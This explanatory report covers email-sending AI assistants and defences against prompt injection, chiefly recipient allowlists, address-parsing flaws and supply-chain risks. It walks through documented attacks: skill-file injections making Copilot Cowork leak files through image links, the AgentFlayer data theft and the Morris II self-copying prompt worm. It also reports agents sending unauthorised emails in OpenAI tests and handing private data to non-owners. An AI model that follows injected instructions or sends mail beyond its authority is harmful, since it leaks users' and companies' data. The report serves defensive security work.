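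The 6,000 failures would put an email's chance of success below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence, if every email had the same independent chance, but they did not. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, written after the first 4,000 emails, Irarrázaval (2026) says that after a few hundred attacks Fiu began to skip emails that resembled earlier ones, and he had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, Fiu noted in its memory that the volume pointed to a coordinated security exercise. It also checked its mail only every few hours, and a commenter on Hacker News predicted that the defence would win because the clumsy attacks in a batch would expose the subtle ones. Maria's assistant would see one dishonest email among dozens of real ones, with nothing to put it on guard.

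Most participants sent a single email and learned little from it because Fiu rarely answered. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker with 20 exchanges would be more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. He also suspects that an attack would have succeeded against a weaker model.

### What developers report

Developers publish the success rates of prompt injections in system cards, the documents that describe safety tests on a new model. Several now use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The benchmark measures how often an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts. The attacks cover coding, tool use and computer use, so email is at most part of what it tests.

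*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures for OpenAI's models. The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan's public record of its own tests, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

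| Model | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | – | – | 94.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20% in one card and 27% in the other, probably because the sets of attacks differ, so scores are best compared within a column. Nvidia's Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight models generally did worse in the tracker. A company that hosts its own model to keep its mail private may therefore rely more on the recipient check than one that uses the best commercial model.

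Results for a single model also depend on the test. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. An automated attacker that adapts to its target succeeded 7.03% of the time in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards, as VentureBeat reports. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes across 129 browser scenarios. A developer who reads only the most favourable figure in a system card could underestimate the success rate by a factor of ten or more.

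A model can also send an unauthorised email when no attacker is involved. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol sent unauthorised messages to outsiders in 12.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 1.7%. With a policy telling the model when to ask for approval, the rates were 8.4% and 1.4%. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so ordinary rates should be lower. An allowlist would block some of these messages too.

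Security companies, by contrast, have an interest in finding that models are vulnerable. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which assesses AI security risks, claims successful attacks in realistic office work on leading models from every provider, including one of Google's Gemini 4 models. If that holds up, low scores on the Gray Swan benchmark partly reflect which attacks Gray Swan happened to collect.

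### Why the answers are so far apart

Wu and colleagues' experiment allows the cleanest comparison because they kept the models, frameworks and goals fixed and changed only the attack, which raised the success rate from at most 8% to 74%. Changing the model while keeping the attack fixed raised it from 57.5% to 85%. In that experiment, at least, the attacker's skill mattered more than the choice of model. Similarly, research on adaptive attacks has generally found that defences that hold against a fixed set of attacks often fail once attackers can study them and revise their attacks.

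Skill probably also explains much of the gap between hackmyclaw and *Your Mailbox Is Mine*. In hackmyclaw, Claude Opus 4.6 did not leak its secret in response to any of 6,000 emails. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model of the same generation, leaked a private email in 12 of 20 trials. Model size may account for some of the gap.

The attackers' goals also differed. Fiu's instructions named one file and forbade the model to reveal it, so every attacker had to ask for something plainly forbidden. Most LLMail-Inject attackers needed the model to send only a one-word email, which looks harmless. Maria's case lies in between. Her assistant routinely forwards information from her mailbox, and no short list of forbidden files could cover everything in it that the supplier shouldn't see.

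The effect of feedback is harder to isolate because no test varied feedback alone. LLMail-Inject participants learned which stage had stopped them, and some used hundreds of attempts to find an attack that passed every stage. A supplier can get the same advantage by practising on a private account if the assistant is a commercial product, but this is much harder if a company built the assistant for itself.

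### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Suppose that each injected email has a chance *p* of success, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, the assistant resists 99% of attacks, but someone who sends 100 emails has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts, however, are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives measured rates for an older Claude model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. These rates and the figures Schneier quotes can be compared with the formula.

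| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula's predictions are too high every time, and far too high at 100 attempts. The last measured figure for Opus 4.5 is also 63%, but this is a coincidence. The predictions are probably too high because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If 10% of attempts succeed in one situation out of ten and none succeed in the other nine, the average success rate for one attempt is still 1%. But after 100 attempts, the attacker has succeeded in only about 10% of situations, because more attempts don't help in the other nine.

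The formula isn't a safe upper limit, though, because it assumes that later emails are no more likely to work than the first. An attacker who learns from each failure raises *p*, as the LLMail-Inject teams did.

The attacker can also send the same email to many assistants instead of repeatedly targeting one. If an injection works 0.2% of the time, sending it to 5,000 assistants produces about ten forged calls on average, even if the attempts are not independent. The attacker doesn't need to be persistent, and each victim would see only one odd email.

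## How a recipient allowlist is checked, and how the check goes wrong

A forged send_email call still has to pass the recipient check before any mail leaves the company. The check runs in code after the model has finished writing, so injected text can change which address the model puts in the call but not whether that address is on the list. Nylas notes that controls of this kind hold "even when the model misbehaves". They also catch ordinary errors, such as an address the model made up. If the list were only in the system prompt, with an instruction to email only colleagues, the supplier's text could lead the model to ignore that instruction, and warnings in the prompt barely helped in Wu and colleagues' tests. Putting the list in the prompt as well as in code still helps, because the model will then make fewer calls that the code has to refuse.

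### The check, step by step

Suppose Maria's company owns the domain company.example and wants the assistant to write only to colleagues. A sound check has six steps:

1. Collect every recipient from the To, CC and BCC fields. (People in BCC receive the message without the other recipients seeing their names.) Refuse a call that has no recipients or has fields the code doesn't expect.
2. Parse each recipient into a display name, a local part (the text before the @ sign) and a domain.
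3. Normalise the result by removing surrounding spaces and putting the domain in lower case.
4. Compare the whole address with a list of permitted addresses, or the whole domain with a list of permitted domains. Only an exact match passes.
5. Refuse the entire message if any recipient fails.
6. Build the outgoing message from the parsed addresses and throw away the text that the model supplied for them.

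Nylas publishes a short Python version of this check. It joins the three recipient fields, strips spaces, converts each address to lower case and takes everything after the last @ sign as the domain. If that domain isn't in a small set of permitted ones, the code raises an error and sends nothing. Nylas puts the check in the one function the assistant must call to send mail. However, that function then passes the original message to the mail service, so it omits the sixth step and relies on the service to parse each address the same way.

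The software company Palantir made a different choice at the fifth step. According to its *Email allowlisting*, its system checks each recipient separately and sends the email only to those who pass. This makes sense for automatic notifications, where one bad address shouldn't stop forty people from hearing about a fault. An assistant is better off refusing to send the message to anyone. If an outsider turns up among ten colleagues, something has probably gone wrong with the message, and its text may be wrong too.

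### Six proposed recipients

A developer might skip the parsing and look only at the To field. The table compares two such shortcuts with the strict check. The suffix match tests whether the field's text ends in company.example, and the search tests whether it contains company.example.

| Proposed recipient | Suffix match | Search | Strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tom@company.example` | Sends | Sends | Sends |
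| `Tom <tom@company.example>` | Refuses | Sends | Sends |
| `tom@thecompany.example` (lookalike domain) | Sends | Sends | Refuses |
| `tom@news.company.example` (subdomain) | Sends | Sends | Refuses |
| To `tom@company.example`, BCC to `kim@outside.example` | Sends | Sends | Refuses |
| `"tom@company.example" <kim@outside.example>` (misleading display name) | Refuses | Sends | Refuses |

The suffix match fails on the lookalike because thecompany.example is a separate domain that anyone could register. It also refuses an honest message to Tom when his name comes with the address, because the text then ends in an angle bracket. A developer who gets complaints about this might switch to the search, which fixes Tom's problem but accepts an outsider who uses Tom's address as a display name. The strict check ignores display names. (A person approving the message might not, since many mail programs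 show the name more prominently than the address.)

There is good reason to refuse the subdomain even though the company owns it. Companies often let an outside firm run a subdomain for newsletters or customer support, and that firm may then handle the mail sent there. If staff use addresses on a subdomain, the developer can add it as its own entry.

### What the check guarantees

If the check is correct and every route for sending email passes through it, a prompt-injected model cannot address mail to anyone who isn't on the list, even if the attack is new and no matter how many times the attacker tries.

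A recipient check must cover every route by which an assistant can send email, and it is easy to miss one. Besides new messages, an assistant may be able to reply, forward, send a saved draft or issue a calendar invitation. AgentMail, which sells email accounts for AI agents, enforces a list of permitted recipients on its own servers. According to AgentMail's *How do I set up allowlists and blocklists?*, that list covers replies, forwards and drafts as well as new messages. A comment on a shared Google document can also trigger an email notification, which a check inside send_email would miss. Google's *Restrict email messages to authorized addresses or domains only* notes that its own delivery restriction blocks such notifications.

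The model must also be unable to edit the list. If the application treats Maria's contacts as the permitted recipients and gives the assistant a tool for adding contacts, an injection can get past the check with two calls, one to add the attacker's address and one to send the email.

The check guarantees only that a message is addressed to permitted recipients. A message to Tom can still contain a false instruction or the full purchase contract, and a permitted recipient can be the person who shouldn't have the data, as the next section discusses. The check also doesn't control what happens after delivery. Tom's mailbox may automatically forward everything to a private account, and an address at company.example may belong to a mailing list with outside members. Google warns that users who can post to Google Groups might be able to get around its restriction. A company that permits its whole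 domain should find out which of its addresses are groups and who belongs to them.

### When the check and the mailer read an address differently

The standards for email addresses allow more than a name, an @ sign and a domain. A local part in quotation marks can contain spaces and even another @ sign, and an address can include comments in parentheses, which software is supposed to ignore. Hardly anyone has such an address, but two programs may interpret one differently. If the check finds one domain and the mailer finds another, the message can go to an attacker even though the check correctly matched the domain it found to the allowlist.

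This happened with Nodemailer, a widely used JavaScript library for sending email. According to GitHub's security advisory *ghsa-mm7p-fcc7-pg87* (October 2025), when a quoted local part contained an @ sign, Nodemailer could treat the text inside the quotation marks as the destination. A check that splits at the last @ sign, as Nylas' does, would correctly read the company's domain and approve the message. If the application then gave the original text to Nodemailer, the email would go to the address inside the quotation marks. Version 7.0.7 fixed this, according to *Email Parser Discrepancy in Nodemailer* by xclow3n, who found the flaw.

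Red Hat's *CVE-2025-13033* rates the effect on confidentiality as high but the overall impact on Red Hat's products as only moderate, because the attacker needs direct control over the destination address. That is an obstacle in many programs, but in Maria's assistant the model writes the address and the supplier may be able to influence the model, so a successful injection would give the attacker that control.

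NextAuth.js, a library that lets people sign in to websites through an emailed link, used Nodemailer, and OSV's *GHSA-5jpx-9hw9-2fx4* describes how an attacker could have received a link meant for someone else. Python's standard email module had a similar flaw up to version 3.11.3. Rapid7, a security company, notes that this flaw could let outsiders sign up where only addresses at a certain domain are allowed.

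xclow3n went looking for the Nodemailer flaw after reading PortSwigger's *Splitting the email atom*, a 2024 study of the same kind of disagreement by a company that makes security-testing tools. PortSwigger's researcher used an encoding meant for non-English text to hide special characters inside an address. GitHub's website accepted the address as belonging to one domain, but once the mail software had decoded it, the hidden characters cut it short and the message went to another. In this way the researcher got GitHub to confirm that a test account owned addresses at microsoft.com and mozilla.com. Related tricks got past domain restrictions on Zendesk support centres and GitLab servers. PortSwigger reported these three cases on 5 February 2024, and the companies took until late April or early May to fix them.

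Some of the disagreement came from the mail servers. Certain versions of Sendmail and Postfix, which deliver much of the world's email, still followed address formats older than the modern internet. Even if a developer made the check agree with the sending library, a server further along could read the address differently.

PortSwigger concludes that using email domains to enforce access control is never safe. That is good advice for a public sign-up form, which has to accept addresses from strangers and can't easily reject the unusual ones. It seems too strong for an internal recipient list, because Maria's company knows what its own addresses look like and its check can reject anything else.

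Later flaws in Nodemailer show why it is better to refuse odd addresses than to rely on reading them correctly. GitHub's *GHSA-cc9r-2j5m-2m83* describes one in which Nodemailer removed a comment from the domain and joined the text on either side into a new domain, which an attacker could register. Of the five checks the advisory compares, a strict standards-based parser and a simple text search both found the trusted domain, although the parser also flagged a defect. Nodemailer's own parser found the real destination, so applications that used it for their check were safe from this flaw.

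The other flaw involved international domain names. Software converts these to plain letters and digits before sending mail, and the usual method first removes invisible characters and replaces variant letters with standard ones. Nodemailer skipped that clean-up. According to GitHub's *GHSA-wmmp-3585-3rmp*, a check could clean up an address, find the company's domain and approve it, while Nodemailer sent the message to a different domain. Human approval could fail in the same way if the screen showed Maria the cleaned-up address, with a domain she trusts.

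The second flaw poses less practical danger because the .com registry doesn't allow anyone to register the domains in the advisory's main examples. An attacker would need a different domain. The report of the flaw suggested switching to a standard conversion function, but according to the advisory, that function stops reading at certain characters, and using it without precautions would have created a worse version of the same problem. Nodemailer 9.1.0 fixed both flaws. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Nodemailer package* lists another 2026 flaw, in which a quoted local part combined with a comment produced a malformed recipient.

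The best repair is to accept only a narrow form of address. The check can limit local parts to unaccented letters, digits, dots, hyphens, underscores and plus signs, and require the domain to match an entry on the list exactly, with no clean-up beforehand except lower-casing. This would have refused every misleading address described above, and the developer would not have needed to know how each program would read it. It would also refuse a real colleague's address if it contained an apostrophe, as an O'Brien's might, so the developer would have to list that address individually.

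The check should then rebuild the address from the parts it approved, and developers should keep the mail library up to date. If the list is short, they can also have the model choose a name, such as "Tom, warehouse", and have the code look up the stored address, so that the mailer never receives an address the model wrote.

### Rules that permit too much

A check can read every address correctly and still permit the wrong recipients if its rule is too broad. Palantir lets administrators permit an exact address, a domain or a wildcard domain such as `*.palantir.com`, in which the asterisk stands for any text. It advises them to make rules as specific as possible, and may require explicit approval before creating a rule that would allow a high-risk target. A rule for a public mail domain deserves the same approval step, because permitting gmail.com for one contractor also permits anyone with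 a free Gmail account.

Wildcards are risky because most systems match them as text patterns, without checking the structure of an email address. AWS's *Identity and access management in Amazon SES*, the guide to permissions in Amazon's email-sending service, restricts recipients with the pattern `*@example.com`. For Maria's company, `*@company.example` matches only addresses at that exact domain, but without the @ sign, `*company.example` also matches addresses at the lookalike domain thecompany.example. The system won't warn anyone about the missing @ because, as AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* explains, this kind of matching doesn't enforce a predefined format. It is also case-sensitive, so it would refuse Tom's address if someone typed the domain with a capital C, which is annoying but safer than allowing a wrong address.

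A missing value can also make a rule too permissive. "Every recipient is on the list" is true of a request with no recipients, since none can fail the test. The AWS condition behind the pattern above works this way, and AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys* advises adding a second condition that the value must exist. Amazon's example policy for email recipients doesn't include that second condition. An email with no recipients is harmless, but the recipients may be somewhere the check doesn't cover, so the first step of the algorithm refuses such calls.

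Products also differ in how they treat an empty list. Nylas' code blocks every recipient if the set of permitted domains is empty. An AgentMail allowlist takes effect only once it has an entry, so an administrator who deletes the last permitted recipient may let the account email anyone instead of no one. AgentMail also lets an inbox's list override the company's, so a broad entry for one inbox takes precedence over a stricter company-wide rule. Google's restriction can exempt internal messages, and it counts parent domains and subdomains as internal.

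All of this evidence comes from product documentation, so it shows how a rule can be too broad but not how often attackers have benefited from one. The fix takes little work either way. Developers can list exact addresses where they know them and exact domains where they don't, adding each subdomain separately. They can also turn the six recipients in the table into automated tests that run whenever someone edits the list.

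### Code that runs after the check

Other software, often written by strangers, usually sits between the check and the mail server. In September 2025, one such package, postmark-mcp, turned out to be stealing email. It let AI assistants send messages through Postmark, an email delivery service, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package. Someone impersonating the company published it on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, and built up trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then added a hidden BCC to every message. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September.

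If Maria's assistant had used this package, the model would have addressed the email to Tom, and the check would have found only Tom's address and approved it. The package would then have added the thief's address, and the mail server would have delivered one copy to Tom and one to the thief. The attack would not have needed prompt injection. The model would have done what Maria asked and the check would have worked correctly, but the package would have added the second recipient after both had run.

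Koi, the security company that found the theft, traced it to a single added line of code. It estimates that the thief received between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, but this is guesswork based on the assumptions that a fifth of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT puts total downloads at just over 1,643, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 a week. Koi also sells protection against malicious packages. The hidden BCC is not in doubt, since Postmark describes it too.

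A bug in non-malicious code can also let someone add recipients. When a program sends an email, it gives the mail server an envelope, which lists the recipients separately from the To and CC lines that people see. The server delivers to the addresses in the envelope. In March 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-c7w3-x93f-qmm8* (2026) reported that Nodemailer copied one envelope setting, the message's size, into its commands to the server without removing line breaks. Anyone who controlled that setting could start a new command and add a recipient. A check on the To, CC and BCC fields would have missed the extra address because it was in a field that should have held a number. The fix is to update the library and give the model a fixed set of fields, each with a type that the code enforces.

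To guard against a malicious package, the company needs a second check that runs after it. In Amazon's service, an administrator can attach the recipient rule to the account that the application uses, and the rule covers To, CC and BCC. Amazon applies the rule when the request arrives, after every package has run, so it would refuse a hidden BCC to an outside address. Cloudflare's *Configure send bindings* describes a similar control, in which the developer lists the permitted addresses in a configuration file and the application can send only to those. These rules work only if the application has no other login that lets it send mail without them.

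Even a rule at the mail provider can't stop a malicious package from sending the text straight to a web server. To prevent that, the company has to restrict which servers the application can contact. Developers should also pin each package to a specific version and review changes before updating, because a good record is weak evidence that the next update is safe. The postmark-mcp package had 15 harmless versions before the malicious one.

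### Volume caps and dry runs

An allowlist doesn't stop an assistant from sending Tom the same message 400 times, or from sending a message meant for Tom to another colleague with a similar name. Nylas recommends a volume cap for the first problem and a dry run for the second.

A volume cap limits how many emails the assistant can send in a given time. Nylas suggests starting with 50 an hour and 200 a day for each mailbox, low enough that a runaway loop reaches the developer's limit long before the mail provider's. The sample code enforces only the hourly limit, which would allow 1,200 emails a day. It counts messages, not recipients, so an email to 300 people counts once. A cap like this limits nuisance and embarrassment but does little against theft, because an attacker may need only one email.

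In a dry run, the assistant writes complete emails and chooses the recipients, but the code records the emails instead of sending them. Nylas advises doing this for at least 14 days and checking the recipients by hand. It considers an assistant unready if it would have emailed the wrong person even once. The sample code reports only the To field, so a developer who copies it should add CC and BCC, where a wrong recipient is easiest to overlook.

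An assistant that occasionally picks the wrong recipient can still get through a two-week dry run without a mistake. If it writes 20 emails a day and picks the wrong colleague once in every 500, the chance that all 280 emails are correct is 0.998²⁸⁰, or about 57%. A dry run also doesn't test for prompt injection unless someone sends the assistant hostile emails during those two weeks.

### When a fixed list is impractical

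A fixed list suits an assistant that writes to colleagues or known customers. Nylas says most assistants in regular use need only one or two domains. A list would block legitimate messages from, for example, a sales tool that writes to any prospective customer. Nylas suggests dropping the domain check there and relying on the volume cap, human approval and software that looks for unusual recipients. Those measures are useful, but together they don't replace the list, because the cap applies regardless of who receives the mail and the other two work only if a person or the software notices a bad address.

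An assistant that only answers incoming mail doesn't need such a large concession. Nylas recommends that the code take a reply's recipients from the message it answers and ignore any the model proposes, so an injected instruction can't add a third party. But the reply still goes to whoever sent the original message, so if the supplier wrote the injection, the attacker receives the reply. Maester's *MT.1116*, an automated security test for AI agents built with Microsoft's tools, is stricter. It recommends removing email tools from agents that don't need them and restricting other agents to a fixed list of recipients that neither the user nor the model chooses.

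Maria's work falls somewhere in between, because purchasing staff deal with new suppliers all the time. Her company could generate a short allowlist for each task, an approach covered later alongside rules that follow the data. A simpler option is to let the assistant send mail only within company.example and save emails to outside addresses as drafts. Maria would then check the address and press send in her ordinary mail program, which the assistant can't operate.

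## How data leaks through permitted recipients

Data can still reach an outsider even when the recipient check works perfectly. The wrong person may read mail sent to a permitted address, or the recipient's software may leak the data when someone opens the message.

The strictest allowlist that still lets an assistant send email contains only the user's own address. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork treated messages to that address as safe, and in May 2026 a security company showed how an attacker could use them to steal files.

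### Copilot Cowork and messages to yourself

Copilot Cowork carries out tasks across Microsoft 365, such as writing documents, sending Outlook email and posting in the chat program Teams. It has the user's permissions, so it can read almost any company file the user can. In PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the attack starts with a skill, a text file that tells Cowork how to do a particular task. People often download skills from the internet, and in this test the user uploaded one that contained an injection.

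The user then asked Cowork for a recap of the week's work. The injected text claimed that a service could create previews of the documents for the recap. Cowork followed it, fetched a download link for each recent file and sent the user a Teams message containing images whose addresses included the links. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images from the attacker's server. Those requests included the links, so the attacker could download the files.

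Five design assumptions made this possible:

1. A skill contains the user's own instructions. Cowork loads skills automatically from a folder in the user's OneDrive (Microsoft's online file storage), but a stranger may have written them.
2. A message to yourself needs no approval. Cowork normally asks before it sends an email or posts in Teams, but it skipped this step when the recipient was the active user. Users had no setting to change that.
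3. Opening a message is harmless. Outlook and Teams could load images from outside servers.
4. A link to a private file is useless to outsiders. Cowork could obtain "pre-authenticated" links, which let anyone who has them download the file.
5. The user can see what the assistant did. Cowork listed its actions but never showed the content of the malicious message, even when the user clicked on the Teams action.

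Correcting the first assumption wouldn't be enough, because an injection can also come from a web page or a connected tool. User approval would help only if the preview revealed the images, and a preview that loaded them would leak the links before the user decided whether to approve. Blocking outside images or requiring a sign-in to open the links would have stopped this attack.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 55%, at 95% confidence and assuming the trials were independent. The injection took up five lines of an 81-line file, each about as long as the lines around it, so a user who skimmed the file could easily miss it.

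In the first tests, Cowork chose automatically between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same injection also worked with Opus 4.7 selected. That model searched more thoroughly and leaked more, including every document from the user's earlier Cowork sessions that week. People are also likely to schedule a weekly recap, and the leak could then recur with nobody watching.

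PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products and advertises it at the end of its report, so independent evidence matters. Willison (2026) drew attention to the case in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, but summarised PromptArmor's account without testing it. More useful evidence comes from a complaint posted on Microsoft's forum six weeks earlier, *Cowork can't send emails?*, in which VirginiaH1 (2026) reported that Cowork had sent a test email to the user's own address but couldn't write to anyone else because the approval prompt never appeared. Cowork's explanation that self-sends "appear to be auto-approved" could have been a guess, but the difference in behaviour matches what PromptArmor described.

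### Microsoft's position and the available mitigations

Microsoft doesn't appear to have replied publicly to this report. According to Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork, approval is the product's "primary safety mechanism" and comes before any sensitive action, including sending an email. The card's description of the approval system mentions no exemption for messages to oneself.

Microsoft has since reworded its help page *Get started with Cowork*. In June 2026, Microsoft promised there that Cowork would ask permission before actions "like sending an email". By August, it promised this only for "certain actions, including writing files". Microsoft gave no reason for the change, which may have nothing to do with PromptArmor's findings.

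Microsoft did fix a different flaw that summer. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes how a script inside a malicious skill contacted the attacker's server through a service meant for syncing files. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June, and Microsoft confirmed the fix on 19 August. The fix does not show whether files can still leak through messages to oneself.

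PromptArmor mainly advises reducing what each user can read, because Cowork can read everything the user can. Administrators can also block downloads from a site in SharePoint (Microsoft's system for shared company files), which stops Cowork from obtaining the dangerous links. But this greatly inconveniences staff, who can then view the site's files only in a browser and can't download, print or sync them or open them in the Word and Excel apps.

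PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) notes that Cowork can still use the content of files whose download is blocked, so an injection could try to put extracts into the image address instead of a link. The guide also recommends that administrators review every custom skill and prohibit the "Don't ask again" option, which lets a user skip later approvals in the same conversation. Prohibiting that option is sensible but wouldn't have stopped this attack, because Cowork never asked for approval.

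PromptArmor had earlier found a related weakness in Claude Cowork, a separate Anthropic product that runs on the user's computer. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, Cowork restricted which servers its code could contact but permitted Anthropic's own. An injection got the assistant to upload a file there with the attacker's account key, so the file went to the attacker's Anthropic account. A rule that permits gmail.com has the same weakness, because anyone can have an account with either service.

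### Replies to whoever wrote first

Nylas' rule for replies permits only the addresses in the "from" and "reply_to" fields of the original message, both of which the sender fills in. The "reply_to" field lets people receive answers at another address, so a message can come from a supplier's usual address and direct the answer elsewhere. A developer who checks the "from" address against a list of suppliers and then sends to the "reply_to" address has not checked the address that receives the reply.

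Permitting everyone in the thread is looser still, because the sender can copy in any address. The code should require each recipient to appear both in the thread and on the company's list.

An assistant that serves the public can't have such a list, and a documented case shows what a hostile first message can do. For *AgentFlayer*, researchers at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, built a replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft had promoted McKinsey's agent on its YouTube channel. Any email sent to the agent's inbox triggered it.

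The researchers first got the agent to email them the names of its data sources and tools. They then used those names to request the contents of a file listing who managed which customer account, and then dozens of customer records from the agent's connected Salesforce database. The file in the replica had only about ten rows, but Zenity Labs says one reply could carry about 100. None of these steps required anyone at the receiving company to click on anything.

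No rule limited the agent's replies to the thread. In the first stage of the test, which the Cloud Security Alliance also describes, the attacker specified in the text which address the agent should use. Limiting replies to the thread would have made little difference, because an attacker could write from that address.

Zenity Labs reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid a bounty of $8,000. Zenity Labs' tests suggest that the fix was mainly a classifier for injected text, which an attacker might evade by rewording the message. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the report "sobering reading", despite expressing an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports.

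Zenity Labs advises developers to specify which addresses can trigger an agent. This suits an internal assistant, but a customer-service agent has to accept mail from strangers. Its developer can restrict what the agent can look up for each sender.

Some senders may not need a prompt injection to get private data. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several AI agents email accounts and had twenty researchers probe them for two weeks. In one case, someone who wasn't the agent's owner asked it for emails and received an unredacted Social Security number and bank account number. The paper reports cases chosen to illustrate failures, so it doesn't measure how often this would happen.

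### Groups, forwarding and ticket systems

A mailing list, an automatic forwarding rule or a ticket system can pass a message to people whose addresses were never checked against the allowlist. There seem to be no public cases of an AI assistant leaking data in these ways, so these examples are based on how ordinary mail systems work.

Suppose purchasing@company.example is a group address for 30 people, two of them outside consultants. The check approves this single address at the company's domain, and the mail server then sends the message to all 30 people. Membership can also change while the allowlist stays the same. If someone adds a supplier's account manager to the group for a project in March, the supplier may still receive the group's mail in October. PromptArmor warns of a similar problem with shared files, because Cowork inherits the user's outdated Teams memberships, and recommends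 regular reviews of who has access. For email, the code could look up a group's members before each message and check them individually. A simpler rule is to permit only personal mailboxes.

No check in Maria's assistant can detect forwarding that Tom has set up in his own mailbox. An assistant may also be able to set up forwarding itself. According to Microsoft's instructions for Cowork, Outlook mail rules need approval, and a detailed card shows the user exactly what the rule will do. The detail is justified because one careless approval of a forwarding rule could divert every later message without another call to send_email. An administrator can block automatic forwarding to outside addresses at the mail server, whoever created the rule.

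A ticket system turns each incoming email into a case that staff, and often the customer, can read. Suppose Maria's assistant emails support@company.example about the late order and includes terms from the purchase contract. If the order number in the subject line matches a ticket that the supplier opened, the system might add the message to that ticket and email the supplier a copy. The supplier would then receive the contract terms even though the check approved only an internal address. Before adding such an address to the allowlist, a developer should find out who can read the tickets and who gets automatic copies.

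### A compromised account

If an attacker has broken into a permitted recipient's mailbox, the attacker can read any message sent to it. The allowlist doesn't block these messages because the recipient is legitimate.

Heil (2026), in *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions*, describes a conference demonstration of how an assistant can make such a break-in worse. A speaker from the security company Altered Security attacked Copilot Cowork. The fictional victim was a finance chief who used a skill to summarise newsletters from her private Gmail account. The attacker tricked her into handing over a sign-in code and eventually gained access to her OneDrive, but not to her Gmail.

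The skill was a 523-byte file in that OneDrive. The attacker replaced it with a version that still produced the newsletter summary but also collected personal data and saved it as a file. The next time she ran the skill, Cowork put the results in her OneDrive, where the attacker could read them. The results included her home address, a credit card number and temporary login details.

The assistant could access data that the attacker could not, and it moved that data to a place the attacker could already reach. No email left the company. Cowork reasoned that the action was acceptable because the data went only to the user's own storage. The earlier attack similarly relied on a message to the user's own Teams account.

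According to Heil, the speaker acknowledged some limits: the attack worked for roughly two months, making a successful malicious skill took a lot of trial and error, and Microsoft is introducing more data protection in Cowork. Heil recommends that companies treat skills like code, with owners, reviews and a record of changes.

### Phishing from a colleague's assistant

An attacker can also do harm without receiving any data. Instructions injected into an email from the supplier could lead Maria's assistant to send Tom, a permitted recipient, new bank details for an invoice or a link to a fake sign-in page.

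Tom may have learned to check the sender's address, but doing so here would make him more likely to trust the message, because it really does come from Maria's account. A mail server that verifies where messages come from would accept it for the same reason. Microsoft tells users in its help page for Cowork that they are responsible for what Copilot does on their behalf, so Maria might have to answer for a message she never wrote or saw.

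Tom's own assistant may read the message too. If the message contains another injection, the assistant may follow it and write to someone else. False information can also pass between assistants, and Shapira and colleagues saw libellous claims spread among their agents.

### Prompts that copy themselves

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi studied this kind of spread in 2024 with Morris II, an experimental worm for email assistants. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and this one was ordinary text. The text had three parts: a jailbreak to give it priority over the model's other instructions, an order to reproduce the text in the output, and a harmful task. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiment.

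The assistants stored incoming mail and retrieved relevant messages when they drafted new ones. If an assistant retrieved the hostile email, it could copy the email's text into the new message, along with private data from the user's mailbox. The recipient's assistant would then store that message, and the process could repeat without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link.

The researchers tested the worm in a controlled setting with 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. If each compromised assistant writes to *n* others that the worm hasn't yet reached, it compromises about *n*/5 of them, so the number of new infections grows when *n* is above five. With 20 messages, each compromised assistant would compromise about four more. A cap of 50 emails an hour, such as Nylas suggests, would slow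 the worm but still let it spread substantially.

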